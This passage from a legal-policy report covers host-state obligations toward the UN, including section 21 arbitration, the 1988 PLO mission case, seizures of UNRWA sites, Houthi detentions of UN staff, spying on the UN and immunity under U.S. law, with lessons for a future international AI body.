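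An aggrieved state has no standing under section 21. Venezuela cannot start a case over its minister's visa, choose an arbitrator, or stop the Secretary-General from settling on terms it dislikes. It could try to bring a claim under the General Convention, which lets its parties take disputes about that treaty to the Court, but the Convention contains much less about entry than sections 11 to 13 of the 1947 Agreement.

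Under section 21, the Court's president can appoint the third arbitrator if the first two fail to agree on one, but the section does not provide for a Secretary of State who names nobody. The Court considered a similar problem in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint members to commissions under their peace treaties. It advised that the three governments had a duty to appoint, but also that the UN Secretary-General could not fill the third seat while they refused. On that reasoning, the United States could prevent a tribunal from forming by not naming an arbitrator. This would break the treaty, but it would also leave the original complaint without a ruling.

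### The PLO office case

The PLO became an observer at the UN in 1974 and opened a mission at 115 East 65th Street, outside the headquarters district. In October 1986 members of Congress unsuccessfully asked the State Department to close the PLO's offices in the United States. Secretary of State George Shultz explained to Senator Bob Dole in January 1987 that the mission's staff were in the country as guests of the UN, and that the United States had to let them enter and remain.

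The PLO's opponents in Congress then attached the Anti-Terrorism Act, without committee hearings, to the bill that funded the State Department, and President Reagan signed it on 22 December 1987. The Act banned any office set up or maintained in the United States at the PLO's direction or with its money. The ban applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary" and was to take effect 90 days after the signing.

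The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) describes what followed. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar asked for an assurance that the mission could carry on as before. American diplomats largely agreed with him about the law. On 5 January 1988 Herbert Okun, the acting head of the US mission, wrote that closing the office would be "contrary to our international legal obligations" and that the administration would consult Congress. Since this was not an assurance, Pérez de Cuéllar invoked section 21 on 14 January. Officials from both sides discussed the costs, place and languages of an arbitration, but the Americans insisted that the talks were informal. On 11 February the UN told the State Department whom it had chosen as its arbitrator and asked the US to name its own, but the US did not name one.

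On 2 March the Assembly voted 143 to none, with the United States not taking part, to ask the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. The Assembly deliberately left out the question of whether closing the office would break the treaty, because that was a matter for the arbitrators.

On 11 March Okun delivered a letter stating that the Attorney General felt bound to close the office "irrespective of any obligations" under the 1947 Agreement, and that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose". A Justice Department official told reporters the same day that the statute had superseded the treaty wherever the two conflicted. On 22 March the department sued in a federal court in New York to close the office, and promised to leave it open until the court ruled.

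The United States argued in writing to the Court that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely" while the New York case was pending. It had earlier maintained that there was no dispute yet, because nobody had enforced the Act. The judges also had to work out for themselves what the two sides disagreed about, because American officials had hardly denied that the treaty protected the mission.

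The International Court of Justice rejected all of this. It held that a dispute exists when one party protests that the other's conduct breaches a treaty and the other persists, even without offering a legal defence. It relied on its 1980 judgment in the Tehran hostages case, which the United States had brought against Iran and in which Iran never tried to justify its conduct under the treaties. The UN did not have to wait for the Act to be enforced, since a decision to enforce it was enough. The New York suit made no difference, because section 21 was meant to settle such disputes without going to national courts first, and the UN had never agreed to let an American judge decide this one. The Court also held that concerns about whether arbitration was appropriate could not override the duty to arbitrate.

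The opinion came on 26 April, 55 days after the request. It was unanimous, and the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, joined it. The United States still did not name an arbitrator.

The case in New York came before Judge Edmund Palmieri, who let the UN submit a brief and let its Legal Counsel address the court. One of the defendants was Riyad Mansour, then the PLO's deputy observer and later the ambassador whose candidacy for Assembly vice-president drew the American visa threat in 2026. The PLO argued that, given the International Court's opinion, an American judge should not rule until the arbitrators had decided.

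In the judgment published by the United Nations, Palmieri gave two reasons for refusing to order the government to arbitrate. First, how the country honours a treaty is a question of foreign policy that American courts leave to the political branches. Second, American courts must interpret American statutes themselves and cannot hand that job to a tribunal. The unanimous opinion from The Hague therefore had no direct effect in the one court that could order the office closed.

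The PLO nevertheless won in Judge Palmieri's ruling of 29 June 1988. The Constitution ranks statutes and treaties equally, and Palmieri held that a later statute displaces a treaty in American courts only if the two are irreconcilable and Congress has clearly shown that it meant to override the treaty. He found no such intent, because the Act did not mention the 1947 Agreement and its clause setting aside contrary provisions "of law" did not purport to set aside treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Forbids U.S. to Close PLO Mission* quotes his finding that the agreement and past practice left "no doubt" about the American obligation not to impair the mission's work. Two months after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that it would not appeal, and the Secretary-General treated the dispute as over.

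Palmieri read the Act generously. The International Court had found that closing this particular office was the Act's "chief, if not its sole, objective", and Palmieri recorded that its sponsors had introduced it after failing to get the PLO's offices closed by request. He did not doubt that they wanted the office shut, but he required proof that Congress as a whole had decided to break a treaty to do it, and a rider that nobody had examined in committee was poor evidence of that. The rule protects treaties from careless drafting, but Congress can still override a treaty by adding a sentence that says it means to.

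### If Congress had been explicit

If the Act had applied "notwithstanding the Headquarters Agreement", Palmieri's own test would have required him to order the office closed, unless he accepted a constitutional objection. Okun had hinted in his letter that the provisions might infringe the president's authority, but that would have been an uncertain defence.

Even with an explicit statute, the United States would still have owed the UN an arbitration, and closing the mission would still have breached international law, because a state cannot rely on its own statutes to escape a treaty. The UN could have obtained further opinions and perhaps an award, but the PLO would have had no office. The UN might have lent it a room inside the headquarters district, where American officers cannot enter without consent, but the Act also banned spending PLO money to further the PLO's interests, so the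 mission would have struggled to pay its staff. Judge Taslim Elias, in a declaration attached to the International Court of Justice's opinion, thought that only an amending Act of Congress could give the Secretary-General what he wanted. Palmieri's reading proved him wrong, but he would very probably have been right if the statute had been explicit.

An award would also have been hard to enforce. Palmieri refused to order the government into arbitration, and a judge who took the same view would be unlikely to order it to obey the arbitrators. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) later suggested the same difficulty, when the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court against the United States without an act of Congress.

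Congress can override a treaty with any organisation based in the United States, including an AI body, in domestic law by passing a statute that is explicit about doing so. Courts in some other countries have less room to put a statute above a treaty. The Dutch constitution, for example, gives certain treaty provisions priority over statutes. Founders choosing a host should examine how its law ranks treaties and statutes as carefully as they examine the text of the headquarters agreement.

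### The requests since 2019

Section 21 returned to the annual resolutions in 2019, after a run of complaints about visas and travel limits. The Assembly said that if the problems remained unresolved after a "reasonable and finite period of time", the UN should seriously consider the clause. By 2021 the Host Country Committee was using firmer wording, recommending that the Secretary-General "now give most serious consideration" to section 21 and take any appropriate steps under it. In November 2022 Iran's delegate cited three consecutive Assembly resolutions and argued that the Secretary-General had an obligation, as well as the discretion, to implement them.

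The condition had no deadline, however, and applying it depended on members who disagreed about the facts. Andreas Hadjichrysanthou of Cyprus, who chaired the Committee in 2022, told the legal committee that views differed on whether the host had made progress, and that the Committee would repeat its recommendation if issues stayed unresolved. This was a weak threat, because the host government had already heard the recommendation and sits on the Committee.

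In the same debate, according to the United Nations' record, Venezuela spoke for a group of states that see themselves as defenders of the Charter and called arbitration the only viable way forward. China also wanted section 21 applied. The European Union preferred dialogue "in a spirit of good faith". Singapore complained that heads of delegation had not received visas and wanted regular talks between the Secretariat and the host. The American representative dismissed calls for formal dispute resolution as "inappropriate, unjustified and counterproductive". The governments pressing hardest for arbitration were mostly American adversaries, which made it easier for Washington to treat the demand as part of its wider disputes with them.

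In resolution 80/172 of December 2025, the Assembly asked the Committee to continue its work and consider further ways to become more effective. The legal committee next debated the subject on 6 November 2026. The Palestinian observer complained that the United States had kept the delegation out for a second year. Sudan's representative also complained that the head of the country's governing council had been unable to deliver its statement. Malaysia's representative argued that the host's obligations should not depend on bilateral relations. News Made Clear reports that the American representative invited missions with concerns to contact the US mission, and repeated the view that travel restrictions and some other benefits fall outside the treaty. The reported remarks did not address the Palestinian or Sudanese case.

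The UN does not appear to have begun an arbitration. The published account of the November debate mentions neither section 21 nor a tribunal, although it is short and could have left them out. Officials' responses to the visa refusals of 2026 are better evidence. In May the UN's deputy spokesman told reporters that "we expect the host country" to issue visas to everyone who needs to take part in UN work, according to PassBlue. In September Secretary-General António Guterres regretted the decision on the Palestinians, according to IANS's *UN chief regrets US denial of visas to Palestinian officials* (2026). A spokesperson for the European Union's diplomatic service went slightly further in EEAS's *UNGA81/Palestine*, urging the United States to reconsider in light of its obligations as host. In January 1988, by contrast, Pérez de Cuéllar wrote that a dispute existed and that he was invoking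 section 21. Guterres could have opened private talks as a first step without outsiders knowing, but naming an arbitrator against the United States would be hard to keep secret.

### Reasons for holding back

Guterres and his lawyers have had reasonable grounds for caution. Talks produced some results in 2022 and 2023, including a looser travel limit for Cuban diplomats and faster handling of Iranian applications. According to the United Nations summary of the 2023 debate, the American representative pointed to fewer visa problems and shorter processing times. Officials who have just obtained a concession for one mission will hesitate to start a case that might jeopardise the next one.

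Arbitration is also poorly suited to most of the complaints. A tribunal would take months to form, and the meeting in question would be over by then. Many disputes depend on facts that only the United States has, such as why a consular officer wanted more information. On travel limits for visiting delegates, where the text favours the United States, the UN might lose, and the contested American reading would become final.

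Bringing a case is also risky for the Secretary-General, because the United States pays the largest assessed share of the UN's budget and has a veto over who holds the office. It used that veto in 1996 to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term. The states with the grievance bear little of this risk, because section 21 leaves the decision to bring a case with the Secretary-General. If the United States again declined to name an arbitrator, it would also be clear that the host can block the only binding procedure in the treaty, which remains in some doubt while the clause is unused.

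The harm from waiting has grown, though. The dispute over the security reservation has been unresolved since 1953. Because the UN has protested, its restraint probably does not count as legal consent to the American view, but protests do not get delegates their visas. American officials have also had seven years to see what happens when the Assembly raises section 21, and in that time visa refusals have spread from individual Russian and Iranian delegates to a whole Palestinian delegation.

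The refusals of 2026 would also make a better case than most earlier ones. The State Department publicly gave its reasons for excluding the Palestinians, which included the Palestinian Authority's cases before international courts. A tribunal could therefore decide, without secret evidence, whether sections 11 to 13 of the 1947 Agreement allow the host to refuse visas for political reasons like these. The ruling would apply to later delegations even if it came too late for this one. The UN would be less likely to lose on this point than on the travel limits or the slow renewals, because the American security argument barely applies to it.

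The United States might well refuse to take part. If it did, the Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did in 1988, and would probably have one within a few months. This time it could ask about the meaning of sections 11 to 13 as well as the duty to arbitrate. An opinion would not force a consulate to issue a visa, but it would give governments friendly to Washington something firmer to cite than a resolution the United States helped to write. Caution was reasonable in 2023, when talks were producing visas, but it is harder to defend after talks failed in two Septembers to get the Palestinian president into the Assembly Hall.

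## Inviolable premises, property and archives

UN buildings are inviolable, which means that state officials may not enter, search or seize them without the organisation's consent. The host complies by staying out, whereas a consulate can break a promise of prompt visas simply by not processing an application. Outsiders can usually tell whether a host has respected a building's inviolability, but they can seldom tell whether a late visa is a breach.

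### What officials may not enter or take

Section 9 of the 1947 Agreement, as signed by the United Nations, makes the headquarters district inviolable. American officers, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may visit as members of the public, but they may not enter on official duty unless the Secretary-General agrees and sets the conditions. Nobody may serve court papers or seize private property there without the same consent.

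Section 9 protects a place, while the General Convention also protects property. Section 3 of the Convention makes UN premises inviolable in every state that has joined. It also exempts UN property, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation "and any other form of interference". The rule covers a UN car parked in Queens and UN money in a commercial bank. It binds legislatures and courts as well as police, so a parliament may not take UN property by passing a statute. Under section 2, courts may not seize UN property to satisfy a judgment even if the UN has agreed to let the case go ahead.

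Neither treaty gives a general definition of premises. In its advisory opinion *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (October 2025), the International Court of Justice treated schools and clinics as premises if the work done there forms part of the organisation's mandate. The Court added that the UN determines whether a building remains its premises, and that states may set that determination aside only "for the most compelling reasons". It was discussing war, in which the UN can lose control of a building, but the point helps any organisation whose host says the organisation has abandoned a site.

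Section 4 of the Convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. This includes a confidential file that a government has lent to the UN. Protection weakens once a document leaves the organisation's possession. In the litigation over the collapse of the International Tin Council in the 1980s, Britain's House of Lords held that papers were no longer part of the council's archives once staff with authority to do so had passed them to outsiders.

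These rules have limits. Under section 9(b) of the 1947 Agreement, the UN must not let the district become a refuge for people avoiding arrest under American law or service of court papers, or for people the United States has to extradite. The clause does not allow police to enter on their own authority, so the UN must either admit officers or bring the person out. The General Convention also obliges the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

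### What the host has to do

The host must also protect the premises from other people, who could take or damage them. Under section 3 of the 1947 Agreement, American authorities must take "whatever action may be necessary" to keep the UN from losing its property in the district, unless the UN has stopped using it. If someone claimed part of the land under an old deed, the authorities would have to extinguish the claim, by compulsory purchase if need be, and the UN would repay the cost.

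The duty to police the surroundings is weaker. Section 16 requires the host to use "due diligence", meaning reasonable effort, to keep unauthorised groups out and prevent disturbances nearby. In December 1964, Cuban exiles fired a bazooka at the headquarters from across the East River while Che Guevara was addressing the General Assembly, but the shell fell into the water. An attack like that does not alone put the host in breach, but ignoring a warning of it might. Inside the district, American police keep order only if the Secretary-General asks them to, and the UN may have to pay for it.

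Section 17 gives the UN the same priority as essential federal agencies when utilities are interrupted or threatened with interruption. The treaty does not name those agencies, so the UN and the United States could still argue about the UN's priority in a long blackout. In return, the UN gives passes to city and state workers who inspect, repair or move pipes and cables inside the district. These passes are sensible, but they provide the kind of access an intelligence service would want.

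### Open seizure: the UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem

The UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees, or UNRWA, has run schools, clinics and relief programmes since 1950. Its East Jerusalem headquarters stood in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood. Israel regards East Jerusalem as its territory, while the International Court of Justice and the Security Council regard it as occupied. The agency's dealings with Israel were based on an exchange of letters from June 1967, in which Israel agreed to protect UNRWA's installations and apply the General Convention to its work.

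In January 2024 Israel alleged that UNRWA employees had taken part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. UN investigators looked into 19 people. The UN dismissed nine of them because they might have been involved, and the investigators found little or no evidence against the other ten. Israel still maintained that Hamas had infiltrated the agency. On 28 October 2024 its parliament passed two laws. The first ended the 1967 arrangement and forbade officials any contact with UNRWA, and the second banned the agency's activities on what Israel considers its sovereign territory. In a letter of 24 January 2025, Israel gave UNRWA until 30 January to leave its East Jerusalem premises, and the agency left without Israel having to enter by force.

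The General Assembly had meanwhile asked the International Court of Justice what Israel's obligations were. On 22 October 2025 the Court found, by ten votes to one, that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises in the occupied territory, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property from interference. The Court said these duties continue during armed conflict. A government that suspects the UN of abusing its privileges must use the treaty's procedures for settling differences, and may not withdraw the privileges on its own assessment. The Court did not rule on whether Israel had broken the law, because it had not been asked to. Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion (UN News, *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory*, 2025).

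Israeli forces entered the empty compound on 8 December. Four days later the General Assembly endorsed the ICJ's opinion by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions, and demanded that Israel respect UN premises (Jewish Virtual Library, *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA*, 2025). On 8 January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to Israel's prime minister that the compound was still UN premises.

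On 20 January, Israeli forces arrived at about seven in the morning, removed the security guards and brought in bulldozers to demolish buildings in the compound, according to an UNRWA spokesperson quoted in To Vima's *Israel demolishes UNRWA buildings in East Jerusalem compound* (2026). Itamar Ben Gvir, the national security minister, led the operation, and the forces raised Israeli flags over the main building. UN Geneva (2026) reports that what was left of the compound was later set on fire. Guterres demanded that Israel stop the demolition and "return and restore" the site without delay, according to the United Nations' *Condemning in 'Strongest Terms' Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah* (2026).

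Israel did neither, and on 17 May its cabinet approved a defence complex for the site, with a military museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister, according to Cyprus Mail's *Israel to establish defence offices in former UNRWA compound* (2026). The defence minister, Israel Katz, called this a decision of "sovereignty, Zionism and security" and said the new institutions would replace "the machinery of terror and incitement", as quoted in The National's *Israel approves army museum on former UNRWA site in East Jerusalem* (2026).

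In August, Israeli forces also entered UNRWA's Kalandia Training Centre, which taught trades to about 350 students. Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026) reports that they went in while UNRWA staff were present, stayed and began works there. Guterres again demanded the site's return. The city was by then investing more than 40 million shekels to turn it into an educational complex, and a municipal boys' high school was due to open there within days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kafr Akab UNRWA complex to be renovated into new educational, community center*. Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026) reports that an UNRWA official described the centre as the agency's last major facility in the city.

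The UN had not used Sheikh Jarrah for a year, but that is a poor defence of the demolition, because the UN was absent on Israel's orders and had never given the site up. Ownership is also disputed. UNRWA USA (2026), a charity that raises money for the agency, rejects press reports that the land belonged to Israel. Ownership matters less than it seems to, because the Convention protects "premises" and does not require the UN to own them.

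The UN could also have sought an advisory opinion under Section 30 of the General Convention, which covers disputes between the UN and a member state about the treaty. Both sides agree in advance to accept such an opinion as "decisive", and Israel joined the Convention in 1949 without reservations. The 2025 opinion answered an ordinary request from the Assembly, so Israel could dismiss it as advice. In another letter of 8 January, to the president of the Assembly, Guterres hinted at taking Israel's breaches of the Convention to the Court, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel’s demolition of Unrwa HQ ‘blatant violation of international law’* (2026). A decisive opinion would have put Israel more clearly in the wrong, but it is hard to believe it would have stopped the demolition twelve days after the letter.

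### Seizure by a de facto authority: Sana'a

The Houthis, an armed movement, have held Yemen's capital, Sana'a, since 2014. The UN recognises a rival government and calls the Houthis "de facto authorities". But the Houthis run the police, courts and prisons in Sana'a, so they are in effect the host of the UN staff who work there, although they have signed no host agreement.

In June 2024 the Houthis seized 13 UN staff in a series of raids. That August they took over the UN Human Rights Office in Sana'a, after making Yemeni employees hand over the keys, documents and vehicles. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded that they leave and return everything. In October 2025 the Houthis entered a UN compound in the city and held 20 people inside. A UN official told the Associated Press that they had taken phones, computers and servers. They left within days, and within a week 12 of the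 15 foreign staff had flown out of Sana'a.

Yemeni employees have fared much worse. The UN counted 73 detained staff in June 2026, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). Patrika News' Hindi-language report *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026) gave a figure of 77 in October, including former personnel. Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026) gave around 70 in late November. These counts cover slightly different groups, so the lower November figure does not show that the Houthis had begun releasing people.

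Two UN employees have died in Houthi detention. The second, Mohammad el Shami, worked for the Human Rights Office and had been in custody since the raids of June 2024, according to The National's *UN outrage as staff member dies in Houthi custody* (2026). The Houthis released his body in late October 2026. His family said he had died about a month earlier and they had only just heard. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that the UN demanded an independent investigation, access to the other detainees and their release.

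The Houthis have instead begun to prosecute detainees. On 23 August 2026 they transferred at least six to a special criminal prosecutor in Sana'a, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). Patrika News reported that by October eight aid workers accused of spying faced a possible death sentence. UN officials have immunity from prosecution for their official acts, and most of the UN's local employees count as officials. The Secretary-General decides whether an act was official, and in the Court's view states must give that decision the greatest weight, but a Houthi prosecutor who regards humanitarian surveys as espionage is unlikely to ask the Secretary-General for a decision.

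The law is less certain in Yemen than in Jerusalem. Yemen is a party to the General Convention, but the Houthis are not its recognised government. The International Court of Justice stated in 2025 that "all parties to the hostilities" must respect UN premises. This suggests that the duty binds armed groups, though the Court did not explain how. UN spokesmen have relied partly on human rights law, which requires humane treatment of any prisoner. The UN also has no procedure for settling the dispute, because section 30 of the Convention covers only differences with member states and the Houthis have no headquarters agreement with an arbitration clause.

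The UN has some leverage, because millions of people under Houthi rule depend on aid, but using it would mean withholding food from those people. In February 2025 the UN suspended its work in Saada, the Houthis' home province, after further arrests, but the arrests continued. The foreigners who left Sana'a in October 2025 had governments that could press for them, while the Yemeni staff had only the UN and Yemen's recognised government, which was at war with their captors.

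### Listening without entering

A host can also spy on an organisation without entering its premises. The public evidence of spying on the UN comes mostly from leaks. In January 2003, when the Security Council was divided over war in Iraq, an official at the US National Security Agency asked the agency's British counterpart to help monitor the delegations of undecided members. Katharine Gun, a translator there, leaked the request, and *The Observer* published it. In February 2004 Clare Short, who had been a British minister when the request was made, said she had read transcripts of Secretary-General Kofi Annan's conversations. Annan's spokesman replied that such spying would be illegal and should stop if it was going on. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, would not confirm or deny it.

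In August 2013, *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents taken by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences the previous summer. Within about three weeks, the number of UN communications it could decrypt rose from 12 to 458. *The New York Times* added that the agency had obtained Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's talking points before a meeting with President Obama. The UN raised the matter with Washington, and in October 2013 its spokesman said American officials had given assurances that they were not monitoring UN communications and would not do so, but the assurances did not address whether they had done so before.

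In April 2023, leaked Pentagon documents appeared to describe private conversations of Guterres. The UN wrote to the American mission that such surveillance was inconsistent with the Charter and the General Convention. If the documents were what they seemed to be, the United States had not kept its 2013 assurance.

No clause in the 1947 Agreement mentions interception. Section 9 bars officers from entering the premises, but an analyst can intercept messages from Maryland without doing so. The UN has a better argument under the General Convention, whose section 3 forbids "any other form of interference" with its property and whose section 4 makes its documents inviolable wherever they are. An American lawyer could answer that the words before "interference" all describe open acts of authority, such as requisition, and that secretly reading a message leaves the UN free to go on using it. That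 reading fits poorly with the rule's purpose, which is to let the organisation work independently. A host that reads the Secretary-General's talking points before a negotiation gains the sort of influence that the other members meant to deny it. It also seems telling that the United States responded in 2013 with an assurance and did not argue that the spying was lawful.

The usual demand for return would not remedy the interception of communications. Israel could give back the land in Sheikh Jarrah, and the Houthis could give back the servers, but nobody can verify that an intelligence service has destroyed every copy of a transcript. For an AI body that holds model weights, copying would be the breach to worry about most. In arbitration under section 21, the UN would struggle to prove its case, because the evidence is secret and the host need only decline to comment. The Assembly could avoid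 this problem by asking the Court whether intercepting UN communications violates sections 3 and 4, which would not require proof of any particular operation. Many governments may not want the Court to answer, because an opinion that interception is unlawful, though not binding, would count against every state with a similar programme, and the NSA documents described Chinese spying on the UN as well.

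Organisations are left to protect themselves. In 2004 Annan's spokesman said that the UN already took technical measures against eavesdropping and would step them up. Good encryption and regular sweeps for microphones do not depend on the host's goodwill, but the UN was encrypting its video conferences in 2012 and the NSA gained access to them anyway. Moving to a neutral country does not remove the risk. Also in 2004, the UN confirmed that technicians had found a listening device in a meeting room at its Geneva offices, and nobody has publicly established who put it there.

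### When hosts respect the rule

Jerusalem and Sana'a are conflict zones, which limits what we can infer from them about a settled host such as the United States, Austria or Switzerland. The Houthis are fighting a war. Israel denied that UNRWA had any right to be in East Jerusalem, and the agency's position there rested on a provisional exchange of letters. The United States accepts that the UN belongs in New York, and American police are not known to have forced their way into the headquarters district since the UN moved there in the early 1950s.

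The objection works better for Sana'a than for Jerusalem. Israel took the compound through legal and administrative steps, not during fighting. Its parliament passed laws, its government sent a letter with a deadline, and a year later police and bulldozers arrived. The cabinet and the city then approved plans for the land. A settled host has the same instruments and would use them in much the same order. Moreover, the host that eavesdropped on UN headquarters was a country at peace.

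An early case in New York also shows that a host can enter lawfully and still do harm. In 1953, during the American campaign against suspected communists, Secretary-General Trygve Lie let the Federal Bureau of Investigation work inside the headquarters, where its agents fingerprinted and questioned American staff. Because Lie had consented, this was not a breach. Inviolability therefore depends on the organisation's head being willing to refuse entry. Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had the agents removed later that year.

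Hosts seem to comply when they still want the organisation on their territory and give up little by obeying. Malaysia is an example, although its case concerned a person, not a building. Malaysian companies had sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert, for defamation over remarks about the country's courts. In 1999 the International Court advised, under section 30, that Cumaraswamy was immune, and the Malaysian High Court followed the opinion the next year. Malaysia gave up very little by complying. Israel, by contrast, would have had to readmit an agency that its parliament had just voted to expel.

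Publicity offers limited protection. It probably helps keep American police out of the district, because an uninvited raid there would outrage nearly every government with a mission in the city. But it did not restrain Israel, whose ministers wanted to be seen taking the compound, and it cannot deter a breach that nobody notices. Support from powerful states may matter more. Britain, Belgium and the European Union condemned the demolition in Sheikh Jarrah, but the United States, Israel's most important ally, had voted against the Assembly's resolution the month before.

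The Court held that Israel could not decide alone whether the UN worked in the occupied territory, but that the UN's presence on Israel's own territory depends on Israel's consent. Any host could try to withdraw that consent and then treat the organisation's premises as an ordinary building. The United States gave up this option in the 1947 Agreement, under which only the UN can decide to move its seat. An organisation whose agreement does not cover withdrawal of consent would have to argue, as the Court advised in a 1980 case about the World Health Organization's office in Egypt, that the two sides must consult in good faith and allow reasonable notice. Founders of a new body would do well to settle how the host may end the arrangement, and what happens to the building in the meantime, as carefully as they draft the clause on inviolability.

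## How national law and sanctions can narrow the protection

A government can weaken an international organisation without interfering with its premises, by changing what local courts may do to it or what local companies may sell to it. The US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of many organisations in 2019, and the Justice Department has since argued that a large UN agency has none. US sanctions have also disrupted the work of a court in The Hague, which the United States does not host.

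### Immunity that a president can withdraw

The *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945) largely lets the U.S. president decide which organisations get immunity in the United States. An organisation qualifies only if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an act of Congress, and the president designates it by executive order. The president may withhold or withdraw any of the Act's immunities "in the light of the functions performed" by the organisation. The president may also revoke the designation entirely after deciding that the organisation or its staff have abused their privileges.

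Presidents have sometimes granted less than the full set of immunities. When Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, in 1983, his order did not exempt its property from search or make its archives inviolable. Barack Obama added both protections in 2009. Interpol has its headquarters in France, so the gap probably did it little harm. An AI body that stored model weights in an American data centre would need those two protections more than any others.

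An organisation can be designated only if the United States takes part in it, which gives the host another way to narrow the protection. In February 2025 President Trump ended American funding for UNRWA. Two months later the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told a court that it was "not apparent" how UNRWA could still qualify for designation. An organisation could therefore lose its eligibility because its host stopped funding it.

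Immunity under a treaty is harder to remove. American courts apply the UN's immunity under the General Convention without needing a statute to put it into effect. The Justice Department accepted in the same letter that the president cannot revoke this immunity and that it probably covers commercial acts. Congress could still override it with an explicit statute, as the ruling on the PLO's office implied, but both houses would have to vote for it.

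But the Convention covers only the UN itself. The United States has never joined the parallel convention for the specialised agencies, so most of them rely on the 1945 Act in American courts. A new AI body with its own founding treaty would fall outside both conventions. Its founders would have to write the immunity into that treaty, in terms that American judges would enforce without further legislation from Congress. A general promise like Article 105 of the Charter would not be enough, because the American government holds that the Charter has no direct force in its courts.

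### The coal plant in Gujarat

For decades it made little difference whether an organisation relied on the 1945 Act or on a treaty. The Act gives organisations the same immunity as "is enjoyed by foreign governments", which was almost complete when the Act was passed. In 1976 Congress narrowed governments' immunity through the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which lets people sue a foreign state over its commercial activities and some injuries, among other exceptions. Courts then had to decide whether organisations' immunity had narrowed too.

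The case that settled this arose from a loan of 450 million dollars by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Farmers, fishermen and a village near the plant sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. The National Law Review lists their claims as negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. The plaintiffs said that the plant had polluted their air, land and water and that the IFC had failed to enforce the environmental conditions in its loan agreement. According to Midpage's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), two lower courts dismissed the suit because they read the Act as preserving the near-total immunity that international organisations had in 1945.

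In Jam v. International Finance Corporation, the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to one on 27 February 2019. Chief Justice John Roberts read "is enjoyed" to mean the immunity that foreign governments have at the time of the lawsuit (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). The ruling overturned decades of precedent, according to Perkins and Pei (2019, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

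The IFC had warned that organisations need more protection than states, because otherwise one member's courts could interfere in the joint work of all. Roberts replied that founders who want more protection can write it into their treaty, as the UN's members did. That is a reasonable answer for a body whose treaty is not yet signed, but it is less helpful to an existing one, whose members, probably including the host that benefits from the gap, would have to agree on an amendment.

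The villagers had won the right to argue that an exception applied, but the courts rejected their argument. A suit under the commercial exception must be "based upon" commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. In 2020 the trial judge held that this suit was based on the operation of a power plant in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022. By then the litigation had lasted seven years without any court deciding whether the IFC was to blame for the pollution.

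### When an AI service counts as commercial

The 1976 statute requires judges to decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that bonds Argentina had issued to deal with a currency crisis were commercial because private companies issue bonds too.

An international AI body that charged for access to a model or rented out its compute would be acting commercially, as OpenAI and Amazon do. It might charge universities in poor countries very little and spend the income on safety research, but a judge would disregard those purposes. Buying is also commercial, so companies that sold the body chips or electricity could sue it. Inspecting a laboratory under powers granted by treaty looks much less commercial, because no private company has such powers. Giving away model access falls somewhere in between.

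The argument that won the IFC its case would do little to help a body that ran its service from an American data centre. If a fault there exposed a customer's data, the harmful conduct would have taken place in the United States. A customer who won damages could then try to seize some of the body's chips, because the rule that protects a foreign state's property from seizure also has a commercial exception. If the body were part of the UN, the General Convention would protect it from both the lawsuit and the seizure.

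There is a good case for allowing such suits, because customers harmed by a body that sells services and answers to no court have no remedy. But the suits would let judges and juries in one member state set the standard of care for a project that belonged to all the members. Founders could meet both concerns by giving the body treaty immunity and requiring it to accept arbitration with its customers.

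### UNRWA in New York and Washington

The UNRWA litigation tests whether a government can also narrow immunity under a treaty by disputing whom the treaty covers. Families of victims of the October 2023 attack sued the agency in New York, alleging that it had knowingly let Hamas use its facilities for tunnels, command centres and weapons stores. In July 2024 the Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was part of the UN and therefore immune, but the Trump administration reversed that position on 24 April 2025.

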